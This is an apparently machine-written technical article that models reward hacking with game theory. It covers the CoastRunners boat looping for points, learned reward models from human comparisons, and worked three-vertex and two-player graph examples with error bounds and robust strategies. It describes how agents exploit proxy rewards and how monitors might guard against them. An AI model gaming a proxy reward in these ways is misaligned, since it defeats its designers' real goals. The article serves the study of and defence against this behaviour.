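# Game-theoretic models of reward misspecification and worst-case exploitation of learned rewards

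## Proxy rewards and games on graphs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between that number and what the designers want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an early and much-cited case, in which OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained boat found an isolated lagoon, where it circled and kept knocking over the same three targets,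 timing each pass to when they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

Circling earned more points than completing the course normally can, so the fault lay in the choice of score. OpenAI traced it to a general difficulty: designers often cannot write down exactly what they want, and fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". DeepMind (2020) gave a more technical diagnosis. The points for targets acted as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps that usually lie on the way to the goal, and a shaping reward can change which behaviour is optimal unless it is potential-based. A potential-based reward assigns every situation a fixed score and rewards each step by the change in that score. Discounting aside, these changes cancel around any closed loop, so the boat would have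 gained nothing by circling, whereas the actual targets gave it points on every lap.

The true reward expresses what the designer wants, here a fast finish. The proxy reward is what the system trains on, here the points. The reward gap on a given step is the true reward minus the proxy reward. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward while losing true reward.

### Policies and learned rewards

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines it by six parts: a set of states; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action; a distribution over starting states; a reward function; and a discount factor λ, which sets how much later rewards count. A state records everything about the situation that affects what can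 happen next. For the boat, that includes its position and speed and which targets are standing. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a non-stationary policy may also take the history into account. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, whose return is r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + …. The measure of a policy is its expected return, the average over the randomness in the process.

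Because the reward function is separate from the other five parts, an analyst can hold those fixed and score the same policy by both the true reward and the proxy. The lagoon policy scores very well by the proxy and very badly by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other.

In CoastRunners the proxy was the game's own scoring rule, but many tasks have no such rule. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed how to fit one to human judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Their reward model is a neural network that takes an observation and an action and returns a predicted reward r̂. Three processes run at the same time. A standard reinforcement-learning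 algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more predicted reward as it acts in the environment. A person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behaviour and picks the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the policy continues training against the new version.

The link between rewards and choices is a formula. Let R₁ and R₂ be the totals of r̂ over the two clips. The model's prediction is

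probability that the person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise choices into scores. If the first total is higher by 1, the predicted probability is about 73 per cent; if it is higher by 3, about 95 per cent. Fitting the network means minimising the cross-entropy loss, the sum over all comparisons of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assume that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes at a steady rate however much the clips differ. The prediction depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂, so adding a constant to the reward of every step changes nothing for clips of equal length, and the comparisons do not determine the zero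 point of the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues set it by rescaling r̂ to mean zero and constant spread before the policy trains on it.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, where the experimenters knew the true reward but withheld it from the program, training on a proxy reward learned from 700 human comparisons gave results close to those of training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. In Qbert, the program never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game confuse raters. The learned reward also rests on feedback about less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. The network extrapolates everywhere else, and a policy trained against it can move into those regions.

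Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, points to another source of error, which more clips of the same kind would not remove. People choose between clips based on what they expect to happen next as well as what the clips show. Suppose a robot has to reach a treasure in the corner of a grid, and two clips both end before it gets there. A person will prefer the clip in which the robot moves closer, although the true reward is zero in both. A model that assumes people compare only the total reward in each clip has to assign reward to moving closer to explain this preference. In Van Roy's example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, and a policy trained on a reward learned from such choices stalled at the top of the ladder.

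### Game graphs and their payoffs

A Markov decision process has one decision-maker and random transitions, while a game graph replaces the randomness with a second decision-maker. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, define a game graph as a finite directed graph in which each vertex belongs to one of two players and has at least one outgoing edge, and each edge has a number. A token starts on some vertex. The player who owns the token's current vertex chooses an outgoing edge and moves the token along it, and this repeats forever. The resulting infinite path is called a play.

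A strategy specifies, for each finite path that ends at one of the player's own vertices, an edge leading out of that vertex, so it may depend on the whole history. A positional strategy depends only on the current vertex, which means the player makes the same move whenever the token returns there. A player with k vertices and two edges leading out of each has exactly 2ᵏ positional strategies, but infinitely many strategies if the token can return to a vertex where she has a choice. According to Dorfman and Zwick, randomising brings no advantage in these games because the players take turns and the moves involve no chance.

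Dorfman and Zwick write about algorithms and do not discuss reward hacking. Neither does much of the literature on graph games, which grew out of logic and program verification. The correspondence with training is an added interpretation, in which vertices stand for states, edges for actions, and positional strategies for deterministic stationary policies. Representing a misspecified reward then requires two numbers on each edge, the true reward and the proxy reward.

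An infinite play needs a rule that turns its endless sequence of edge payoffs w₀, w₁, w₂, … into a single number. The mean payoff is the long-run average,

MP = lim inf (as n → ∞) of (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ₋₁) / n.

The limit inferior is used because the ordinary limit may not exist. Suppose a player can choose a payoff of 1 or 0 at each step. She takes 1 once, then 0 twice, then 1 four times, then 0 eight times, doubling the length of the block each time. Her average is exactly one third after every block of zeros and approaches two thirds after the blocks of ones, so it never converges. Using the limit inferior credits her only with the average she sustains, one third, whereas the limit superior would give two thirds.

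On finite graphs, the choice between limit superior and limit inferior matters little. If both players use positional strategies, the token follows a path into a cycle and repeats that cycle forever, so the limit exists and equals the average payoff around the cycle. Dorfman and Zwick use the limit superior and remark that the other definition makes essentially no difference. The choice matters more on infinite graphs. In *Positionality of mean-payoff games on infinite graphs*, Ohlmann (2023) compares four versions of the objective, with limit superior or limit inferior and with a strict or non-strict threshold, and finds that positional strategies suffice for the player pursuing the objective under only one of them.

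The discounted sum weights early payoffs more heavily:

DS = w₀ + λw₁ + λ²w₂ + λ³w₃ + …, with λ between 0 and 1.

This sum always converges on a finite graph, since the payoffs are bounded and their weights shrink geometrically. With λ = 0.5, a payoff ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value; with λ = 0.9, it counts for about a third. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) applies both rules to the same graph with the same rewards, and considers only positional strategies because each player always has an optimal strategy of that form under either rule. Changing a finite number of payoffs at the start of a play can change the discounted sum but not the mean payoff, and this difference can determine whether an agent hacks its reward.

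### A three-vertex example

One player makes every move on a graph with vertices s, f and g. The token starts at s and can move to f or g, each of which has a self-loop as its only outgoing edge.

| Edge | True reward | Proxy reward | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| s → f | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| f → f | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| s → g | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| g → g | 0 | 2 | −2 |

In the boat race, f would correspond to racing properly and g to the detour through the lagoon, which loses points at first but earns many afterwards. The player's only decision is at s, so there are two positional strategies.

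Under the mean payoff, going to f gives a true average of 2 and a proxy average of 1. Going to g gives a true average of 0. Its proxy average after n steps is (−3 + 2(n − 1)) / n = 2 − 5/n, which tends to 2, so the initial −3 does not affect the long-run average. An agent that maximises the mean proxy payoff therefore goes to g and gets a true payoff of 0 instead of the 2 it would get at f.

With discounting the entry cost stays in the account. The proxy returns are

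to f: 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ),

to g: −3 + 2λ + 2λ² + … = −3 + 2λ / (1 − λ).

The agent prefers g when the second expression exceeds the first. Multiplying both sides by 1 − λ, which is positive, gives −3(1 − λ) + 2λ > 1, or 5λ > 4, so the agent prefers g only if the discount factor is above 0.8. At λ = 0.5, the proxy returns are 2 for f and −1 for g, and the agent does what the designer wants. At λ = 0.8, both are 5. At λ = 0.9, they are 10 and 15, so the agent goes to g and its true return is 0 instead of 20.

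The patient agent therefore hacks the proxy, while the short-sighted agent behaves well with the same faulty proxy because the entry penalty deters it. A designer testing this proxy with λ = 0.7 would see faultless behaviour and could easily conclude that the reward was sound. Short test runs would mislead in the same way, because the two routes earn the same proxy total over five steps and g comes out ahead only from the sixth step on. This five-step threshold matches the discount threshold of λ = 0.8, where 1/(1 − λ), a common measure of how far ahead a discounting agent effectively looks, is 5.

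Patience leads to hacking here only because the hack reduces proxy reward at first and increases it later. If the edge into g gave a proxy reward of 3 and the loop at g gave none, the proxy return from g would be 3 at every discount factor. The agent would then choose g only for λ below two thirds, so the impatient agent would be the one to hack.

Van Roy uses a similar three-state example with random transitions. Each time the agent tries to leave a common state, it succeeds only with a small probability. It must then pass through an intermediate state with reward −1 to reach a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state. The proxy equals the true reward except at the intermediate state, where it is M/20. If M is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough, the agent maximizes its average proxy reward by staying at the intermediate state. Its true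 average reward is then −1, the lowest that any policy can produce. The proxy's error is a natural one, since it gives a state on the way to the goal some credit, and that credit is small compared with M. The error does so much damage because the agent can collect this credit at every step but can reach the goal only rarely.

### Complexity classes and running times

Finding the best strategy in the three-vertex example takes a few lines of algebra. With thousands of vertices and a real opponent, a game model's usefulness depends on how fast an algorithm can solve it. The basic case is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The maximiser wants a high payoff and the minimiser wants a low one. The value of the game is the payoff that the maximiser can guarantee and the minimiser can prevent her from exceeding.

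Complexity theory mainly studies yes-or-no questions, such as whether the maximiser can guarantee a mean payoff of at least c from a given vertex. P is the class of questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if nobody knows a fast way to find it. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a certificate. The mean-payoff question belongs to both NP and coNP, which Ohlmann (2026), in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games*, calls a simple consequence of the fact that positional strategies suffice. The certificate for "yes" is a positional strategy for the maximiser. Once she commits to it, only the minimiser has choices left,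 so a polynomial-time algorithm can find the cycle with the lowest average that he can reach and check that this average is at least c. A positional strategy for the minimiser certifies "no" in the same way. A question is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP. Most researchers believe that NP-complete questions have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it. A question in both NP and coNP cannot be NP-complete unless the two classes are equal.

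Several kinds of running time lie between polynomial time and exponential time such as 2ⁿ. A pseudopolynomial algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the numbers in the input, rather than in the number of digits needed to write them. Dorfman and Zwick describe it as polynomial when the edge costs are integers in unary notation, where a cost of one million takes a million strokes. The same cost takes 20 digits in binary, so a pseudopolynomial algorithm is fast on small payoffs and can be very slow on large ones. Subexponential time, such as 2 to the power √n, grows more slowly than 2 to the power cn for every positive constant c. Quasipolynomial time is n to the power of a polynomial in log n. The simplest example that isn't polynomial is n to the power log n, which equals 2 to the power (log n)² when logarithms are to base 2. The subexponential and quasipolynomial examples both equal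 2²⁵⁶ at n = 65,536, and for larger inputs the quasipolynomial one is smaller, by a rapidly growing margin. These terms describe how running time grows, so they are of little help in predicting which algorithm is faster on a graph of modest size.

Whether mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question, but the known upper bounds improved in 2026. In *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, Soleymani and Farina (2026) studied the more general problem of finding a point that a certain kind of function leaves (almost) unchanged. Solving mean-payoff games reduces to this problem. For d unknowns and a suitable level of accuracy, they lowered the running time from exp(O(√d log² d)), which is subexponential, to exp(O(log³ d)), which is quasipolynomial. Dorfman and Zwick note that OpenAI has also announced a quasipolynomial algorithm for mean-payoff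 games.

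## Turning a reward gap into a two-player game

The example with vertices s, f and g had one player and a known table of true rewards. A real designer doesn't have such a table; if she did, she would train on it. To find out how much true reward she could lose by using a faulty proxy, she can add an adversary to the model and work out what happens when he plays as well as he can. She can put the adversary in any of three places.

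### Three places for the adversary

| Model | Who moves | What each side knows | What is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Uncertain reward | The designer fixes a policy, then "nature" picks the true reward from a set around the proxy | The designer knows the proxy and the set; nature also knows her policy | The designer gets the true payoff, nature its negative |
| (b) Hostile opponent | The designer's side and the opponent move the token, each at their own vertices | Both know the graph, the true reward and all past moves | The designer gets the true payoff, the opponent its negative |
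| (c) Proxy maximiser | The designer commits to a strategy, then the trained agent responds | Both know the graph and both rewards; the agent also knows her strategy | The designer gets the true payoff, the agent the proxy payoff |

In the uncertain-reward model, the adversary represents what the designer doesn't know about the reward. Game theorists call this player Nature, meaning a player with no interests of its own. Treating Nature as hostile lets the designer prepare for the worst reward consistent with what they know.

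The hostile opponent is an ordinary player whose vertices might represent users who probe a deployed system for weaknesses, or the trained agent itself if the designer wants to assume nothing about what it has learned. The proxy maximiser is closest to the reward hacking in the boat race. The agent neither pursues nor opposes the true reward, and the designer bears the result of its choices. The designer's vertices might represent a monitor or a filter whose behaviour she fixes before the agent acts. Both models assume that she knows the true reward, which is reasonable if she can judge a finished race but could not turn that judgement into a training signal.

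The last two models can give very different answers. Suppose the adversary owns s, and s has a third exit to a vertex h whose self-loop has a true reward of −10 and a proxy reward of −5. Under the mean payoff, a hostile opponent moves to h and the designer gets −10. A proxy maximiser still goes to g, because the proxy reward is 2 there and −5 at h, and the designer gets 0. A hostile opponent can do anything a proxy maximiser can, so the amount the designer can guarantee against the opponent is a lower bound on what she gets from the agent, though it may be far too low to be informative.

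No published work seems to apply mean-payoff or discounted games on graphs to reward hacking by name, although an exhaustive search might find some. Papers on graph games usually have other applications. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), for example, motivates the mean payoff with a solar plant that makes hydrogen and has to stop now and then for cleaning, so that only its average output matters. The closest work on reward hacking is *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026). An adversary chooses the true reward, as in the uncertain-reward model, but the game is played on a Markov decision process in which the adversary controls no vertices.

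### What a bounded error can cost

Suppose that the true reward and the proxy differ by at most δ on every edge. Along any play, the averages of the two rewards then differ by at most δ after any number of steps, so the two mean payoffs also differ by at most δ. Write T(π) and P(π) for the true and proxy mean payoffs of a policy π. Let π̂ be a policy that maximises P, and π* one that maximises T. Then

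T(π̂) ≥ P(π̂) − δ ≥ P(π*) − δ ≥ T(π*) − 2δ.

The outer two steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy payoff than π̂. An agent that optimises the proxy perfectly therefore loses at most 2δ of true mean payoff. The same bound holds when transitions are random, because averaging preserves the inequality.

With discounting, an error of δ at step t contributes at most λᵗδ, so the total error is at most δ/(1 − λ). The same chain of inequalities then limits the loss to 2δ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.99 this bound is 200δ, but discounted returns sum rewards over an effective horizon of 100 steps, so the loss per step is still at most 2δ.

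In the original three-vertex example, the mean payoff depends only on the two loops. The proxy is 1 too low for the loop at f and 2 too high for the loop at g, so δ = 2 and the bound on the loss is 2δ = 4. The agent goes to g and loses 2. This loss equals the sum of the two errors (1 + 2) minus the margin by which g beats f on the proxy (1). The loss could reach 4 only if the proxy were also 2 too low for f and gave both loops the same value. For example, the true payoffs could be 4 at f and 0 at g, with a proxy value of 2 for both. The agent would then be indifferent and might pick g, so the factor of 2 in the bound cannot be reduced.

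The discounted bound is looser here because the entry edge into g now counts, and its error is 3. At λ = 0.9 the bound is 60, while the actual loss is 20. The bound assumes the largest error at every step, although the token crosses that edge only once. Averaging the error over the steps a policy actually takes gives a tighter bound. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures misalignment this way, as the mean absolute reward gap over the states and actions that a policy visits. (It defines the gap as proxy minus true reward, which has the same absolute value.) By the same argument as before, the loss is at most this average for π̂ plus this average for π*, which gives 2 + 1 = 3 in the mean-payoff example. To compute this bound, the designer would need to know which states and actions π* visits, and a designer who knew that would have little need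 for the proxy.

The 2δ bound is most useful when errors are small compared with the differences between policies. If the best policy beats every alternative by more than 2δ in true payoff, an agent that maximises the proxy will choose it. Going to f beats going to g by 2, so any proxy with loop errors below 1 would have sent the agent to f. With δ = 2, the bound exceeds the difference between the two loops and doesn't rule out either one. For a reward learned from human comparisons, the designer may have no value for δ, because fitting limits the average error on the training data but not the error on any single edge.

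### Why independent errors leave no game

So far the agent has treated the proxy as the true reward. A cautious designer might instead choose the policy with the best worst case over the set of possible true rewards. This is a max–min problem in which the designer maximises over policies and nature minimises over rewards.

Suppose the proxy gives edge e the weight w(e), and the true reward may lie anywhere within δ(e) of it, independently of the errors on other edges. Nature's best choice against every policy is then to lower each weight to w(e) − δ(e), because lowering a weight never helps the designer and leaving one weight alone doesn't let nature lower another further. The order of moves doesn't matter, since nature would choose the same reward without seeing the designer's policy. The designer can therefore use the lowered weights and solve an ordinary one-player problem.

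If the margin δ is the same on every edge, planning for the worst case gives no protection against reward hacking. Subtracting δ from every weight lowers every policy's mean payoff by δ, so the ranking of policies stays the same and the policy with the best worst case is the one that maximises the proxy. The same holds for discounted sums, where every policy loses δ/(1 − λ). In the example with δ = 2, the worst case is 1 − 2 = −1 for the loop at f and 2 − 2 = 0 for the loop at g, so the cautious designer sends her agent to g, as the reward hacker did. Caution changes her decision only if she trusts some edges more than others. If her margin is 1 for the loop at f and 3 for the loop at g, the worst cases are 0 and −1, and she picks f.

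Any of three changes makes this a real game again. The first is to link the errors. If the designer knows that the proxy overrates only one of the two loops, nature will choose f as the faulty one against a policy that goes to f, and g against a policy that goes to g, so the worst reward now depends on her policy. The second is to measure regret, the payoff lost relative to the best policy for the same true reward. Nature then gains by raising the rewards on edges her policy avoids as well as by lowering those on edges it uses. The third is to give the opponent vertices of his own.

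Liu and colleagues link the errors through a correlation. They start from a reference policy and assume that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r over the states and actions this policy visits. Nature may pick any true reward with that correlation and with a fixed mean and spread under the reference policy. If it lowers the reward in one place, it has to raise it somewhere else to keep the mean. Let z be the new policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Let D be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, that is, between the discounted frequencies with which they take each action in each state. D is zero if the frequencies agree and grows as they move apart. Liu and colleagues prove that the true reward improves on the reference policy by at least

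r·z − √(1 − r²) · √(D − z²),

in standard deviations of the true reward. The term D − z² is never negative, and it measures the part of the change in behaviour that the rise in proxy reward does not account for. Take r = 0.6 and a policy with z = 1. If D = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.6. If D = 2, it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so a policy with the same proxy score may be worse than the reference policy. Unlike the uniform margin, this worst case does penalise policies that earn their proxy reward by going somewhere new.

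The formula holds only for policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the correlation places no constraint on the true reward, and nature can make it arbitrarily bad. For example, the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that finds an isolated lagoon the reference policy never enters.

### A guarantee that survives small errors

A designer with a hostile opponent faces a game even if she knows the weights exactly, and she may also have them slightly wrong. Balachander, Guha and Raskin (2020), in *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games*, study this case for program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that interact with an environment. Their first proposition is that if every weight in a zero-sum mean-payoff game is off by less than δ, a strategy that guarantees a payoff of c in the modelled game guarantees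 more than c − δ in the true game.

The proof considers each play separately. The errors change the weights but not the graph, so any play that can arise against the strategy in the real game can also arise in the modelled game. Its mean payoff in the modelled game is at least c, and the errors lower it by less than δ. The guarantee therefore holds however the opponent chooses his moves, whether perfectly, clumsily or at random.

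Balachander and colleagues do not apply their result to proxy rewards, but it can be applied by treating the proxy as the modelled weights and the true reward as the real ones. If a designer computes her best strategy from the proxy, the value it guarantees under the true reward is at most δ lower than the value it guarantees under the proxy. The best guarantee available under the true reward might be up to δ higher than the proxy suggested, so her strategy is within 2δ of the best she could have secured. The bound for a lone agent is the special case in which the opponent owns no vertices. Balachander and colleagues leave discounted sums to later work, but for zero-sum games the same play-by-play argument works with δ/(1 − λ) in place of δ.

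This argument depends on the two players having opposed interests. If the second player instead maximises a payoff of his own, a small error in the weights can change his best response and lower the first player's payoff by any amount.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A guarantee against every opponent may be a poor guide if no opponent intends harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, raise this objection to measuring AI risk by worst-case value. They point out that worst-case value is what a knowledgeable and malicious agent would bring about, whereas alignment research mainly worries about an agent that pursues some other goal and causes a catastrophe as a by-product. People who clear a rainforest are a catastrophe for the animals in it, but people who set out to torture those animals would be far worse. Vertex h is a numerical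 example of the same point, since only a malicious player would move the token there.

Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points. Baseline value is the true return if the designer deploys no agent. Orthogonal value is the true return of a sequence of states that is statistically independent of the true reward and drawn from the probability distribution with the shortest description as a computer program. Performance is η-catastrophic if it has fallen at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value. In their toy example, a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a return of about 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

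Their example from the building game Minecraft shows why this differs from the worst case. A designer wants a beautiful city and is terrified of spiders. Randomly placed blocks would leave the designer without a city, which is a disaster for someone who has spent years building one, but they wouldn't form the giant spider-shaped buildings that a malicious agent would make.

This gives a better scale for judging outcomes, but it does not tell a designer how to choose a strategy. She may still want a firm floor and object only to giving up ordinary performance for it. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, show how to have both, in what they call beyond worst-case synthesis. The input is a game graph, a probabilistic model of how the opponent usually behaves, and two thresholds μ and ν, with ν the higher. The task is to find a strategy with finite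 memory that meets two conditions:

- every play, against every possible opponent, has a payoff above μ;
- the expected payoff against the modelled opponent is above ν.

Their introductory example is a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes. Driving is fastest on average, at 33 minutes, but heavy traffic can make her late. Cycling is safe and takes 45 minutes. A better plan is to wait at the station for the train and return home for the bicycle if the train is delayed three times in a row. This never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37. She has to count the delays, so the plan is not a positional strategy.

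*Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* also works through a mean-payoff case. From a home vertex, a safe round trip of two steps earns 1 per step. A risky round trip earns 0 on the way out, and the opponent then chooses whether the way back earns 9 or −1. In the model, the opponent chooses each with probability one half. After a risky trip that earned −1, the combined strategy makes one safe trip before another risky one.

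| Strategy | Worst-case mean payoff | Expected mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | −1/2 | 2 |
| Combined | 1/4 | 5/3 |

In the worst case the combined strategy earns 0, −1, 1 and 1 over four steps, an average of 1/4. No positional strategy, even a randomised one, has both a positive guarantee and an expectation above 1. If a positional strategy takes the risky trip with any positive probability, it could take that trip every time and the opponent could always answer with −1.

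Longer phases bring the expectation closer to 2. Suppose the player makes five risky trips in a row, then makes five safe trips only if her total from the risky ones is not positive. A single 9 outweighs four losses of 1, so she needs the safe trips only when all five risky trips go badly, which has probability 1/32 under the model. Her expected mean payoff rises to 65/33, or about 1.97, and her guarantee is still 1/4. The improvement comes from checking the total, since alternating blindly between five risky and five safe trips would give an expectation of only 1.5.

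The general theorem follows the same plan. If the player can keep the token within a part of the graph, can guarantee a positive mean payoff there, and has a model of the opponent that gives each of the opponent's edges a positive probability, then for every ε > 0 she has a finite-memory strategy with two properties. It keeps the mean payoff above zero against every opponent, and it comes within ε of the highest possible expected payoff against the modelled one. As the risky phase gets longer, the chance that it needs repair shrinks exponentially, while the length of the repair grows only linearly. The player can therefore guarantee a positive mean payoff while giving up almost no expected payoff, although the guaranteed amount may be lower than under the safe strategy, as in the earlier example, where it was 1/4 instead of 1.

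For a trained agent, the probabilistic model could describe its behaviour in testing, and the worst-case threshold would cover anything else it might do once deployed. Again, this is an added interpretation. The designer would then optimise for the agent she has observed without relying on it to keep behaving that way. She would still need to know the true reward at least approximately, because both thresholds refer to it.

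Bruyère and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a strategy exists for the mean payoff is in both NP and coNP, like the worst-case question alone. The expectation alone is in P. Combining the two requires more memory, since the player may need a pseudopolynomial number of memory states. For the commuter's problem, the worst-case and expected versions each take polynomial time, but the combination is NP-hard.

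In the mean-payoff case, strategies with infinite memory can achieve more than finite-memory ones, and Bruyère and colleagues left open how hard it is to decide what they can achieve. Clemente and Raskin (2015) settled this question in *Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives*. The problem is still in both NP and coNP when the guarantee concerns a single payoff, but it becomes coNP-complete when there are guarantees on several payoffs at once.

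Guaranteeing a minimum for one payoff can also make another worse. In an example from Clemente and Raskin, a machine handles tasks in either a slow setting that uses little energy or a fast one that uses more. Staying in the slow setting uses 3 units of energy per task on average, but in the worst case each task takes 60 units of time. A strategy that switches between the settings to guarantee an average of 24 units of time uses 14 units of energy. A designer who requires a minimum true reward while the agent pursues a high proxy reward could face a similar trade-off.

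Clemente and Raskin also consider a weaker requirement, under which the payoff must stay above the floor with probability one rather than in every play. This version of the problem is in P even with several payoffs. However, the probability comes from the model of the opponent, so the guarantee no longer holds if the opponent departs from that model.

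## Zero-sum games: existence and computation of worst-case strategies

Against a hostile opponent, the designer looks for the strategy with the highest guaranteed true payoff. The numbers on the edges are then true rewards, and the proxy plays no part, because a hostile opponent doesn't care about it. Call the maximiser the guard and the minimiser the exploiter. A small game will serve as the running example:

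| Edge | Who chooses it | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a → a | guard | 1 |
| a → b | guard | 4 |
| b → a | exploiter | 0 |
| b → b | exploiter | 3 |

The guard can stay at a and collect 1 per step, or collect 4 by moving to b, where the exploiter chooses what happens next. Each player has only two positional strategies but infinitely many that depend on the history of play, so it isn't obvious that a best strategy exists, or that an algorithm could find one in a larger game.

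### Why neither player needs memory

Under both the mean payoff and the discounted sum, each player has a positional strategy that is optimal from every starting vertex, even against opponents who remember the whole play. Game theorists call this positional determinacy. According to *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (Loff and Skomra, 2026), Gillette claimed it for the mean payoff in 1957 with a faulty proof, which Liggett and Lippman corrected in 1969. In 1979, Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski published a proof for game graphs that replaces the infinite game with a finite one.

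In the finite game, the players move the token as before but stop as soon as it returns to a vertex it has already visited. This closes a cycle, and the payoff is the average reward on that cycle. With n vertices the game lasts at most n moves, so backward induction solves it, working back from the final positions and choosing the best move for the player whose turn it is. From a, the guard can loop immediately for a payoff of 1. If she moves to b, the exploiter can return to a, which closes a cycle with average (4 + 0)/2 = 2, or loop at b for an average of 3. He returns to a because 2 is lower, so the guard moves to b and gets 2.

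Let c be the value of this first-cycle game. The guard can use her strategy for it in the infinite game. She keeps a record of the path, and whenever the token closes a cycle, she deletes that cycle and continues from the shortened record. The record never contains a repeated vertex, so the finite strategy always gives her a move. Each deleted cycle has an average of at least c, and at most n − 1 edges remain on the record at any time. Those few edges don't affect the long-run average, so she guarantees at least c. By the same argument, the exploiter can keep the average from exceeding c.

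This strategy still needs the record, but a change to the finite game removes that need. In the changed game, both players forget the earlier path when the token first reaches z, a chosen vertex of the guard's. The argument with deleted cycles still works, with at most 2(n − 1) edges left over, so the value stays the same. The guard now moves from z only once, because a return to z ends the game, and the path before z no longer affects the result. One edge out of z is therefore always best, and she can delete the others without lowering the value from any starting vertex. Repeating this for each of her vertices leaves one edge at each, which is a positional strategy.

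For discounted sums, a shorter argument goes back to Shapley in 1953. Give every vertex v a number x(v) as a guess at its value, and improve the guesses by looking one step ahead:

new x(v) = the best of w(v → u) + λ·x(u) over all edges v → u,

where "best" means the maximum at the guard's vertices and the minimum at the exploiter's. If two sets of guesses differ by at most D at every vertex, the new guesses differ by at most λD, since taking a maximum or a minimum can't widen a gap. A map that shrinks distances like this is a contraction. Banach proved in 1922 that every contraction has exactly one fixed point, here a set of numbers that the update leaves unchanged, and that repeated updates approach it from any starting point. In the example with λ = 0.5, the guesses for a and b go from (0, 0) to (4, 0), (4, 2), (5, 2) and (5, 2.5). The fixed point is (16/3, 8/3), and the larger of the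 two errors halves at every step.

The fixed point also supplies the strategies. At each of her vertices, the guard takes an edge that attains the maximum. Whoever moves, x at the current vertex is then at most the reward on the next edge plus λ times x at the next vertex. Applying this inequality t times along a play gives

x(v₀) ≤ w₀ + λw₁ + … + λᵗ⁻¹wₜ₋₁ + λᵗx(vₜ).

The last term tends to zero as t grows, so she receives at least x(v₀). The exploiter can limit her to that amount by taking edges that attain the minimum.

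Shapley's theorem also covers random transitions and simultaneous moves, although with simultaneous moves the players may have to randomise. For the mean payoff, Gillette gave an example with simultaneous moves in which no memoryless strategy is optimal, and Loff and Skomra note that game theorists did not prove that such games have a value until the 1980s. A designer whose monitor and agent act simultaneously therefore can't rely on positional determinacy under the mean payoff.

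When players take turns, a hostile exploiter can do as much damage with one fixed action per state as by adapting to past play, and the guard gains nothing by remembering past play. This depends on each state containing all relevant information and on the guard having a single objective. Memory helps in beyond worst-case synthesis because the player wants both a guarantee and a high expected payoff, and it can also help in games with several payoffs.

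### From discounting to the long-run average

Multiplying a discounted sum by 1 − λ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards. If both players use positional strategies, the token ends up repeating a cycle, and the weighted average approaches the cycle's ordinary average as λ approaches 1. In the running example, at every discount factor, the guard moves to b and the exploiter returns to a. The value at a is 4/(1 − λ²), and multiplying it by 1 − λ gives 4/(1 + λ). This is 2.67 at λ = 0.5, 2.11 at λ = 0.9 and 2.01 at λ = 0.99, and it approaches the mean-payoff value of 2 as λ approaches 1.

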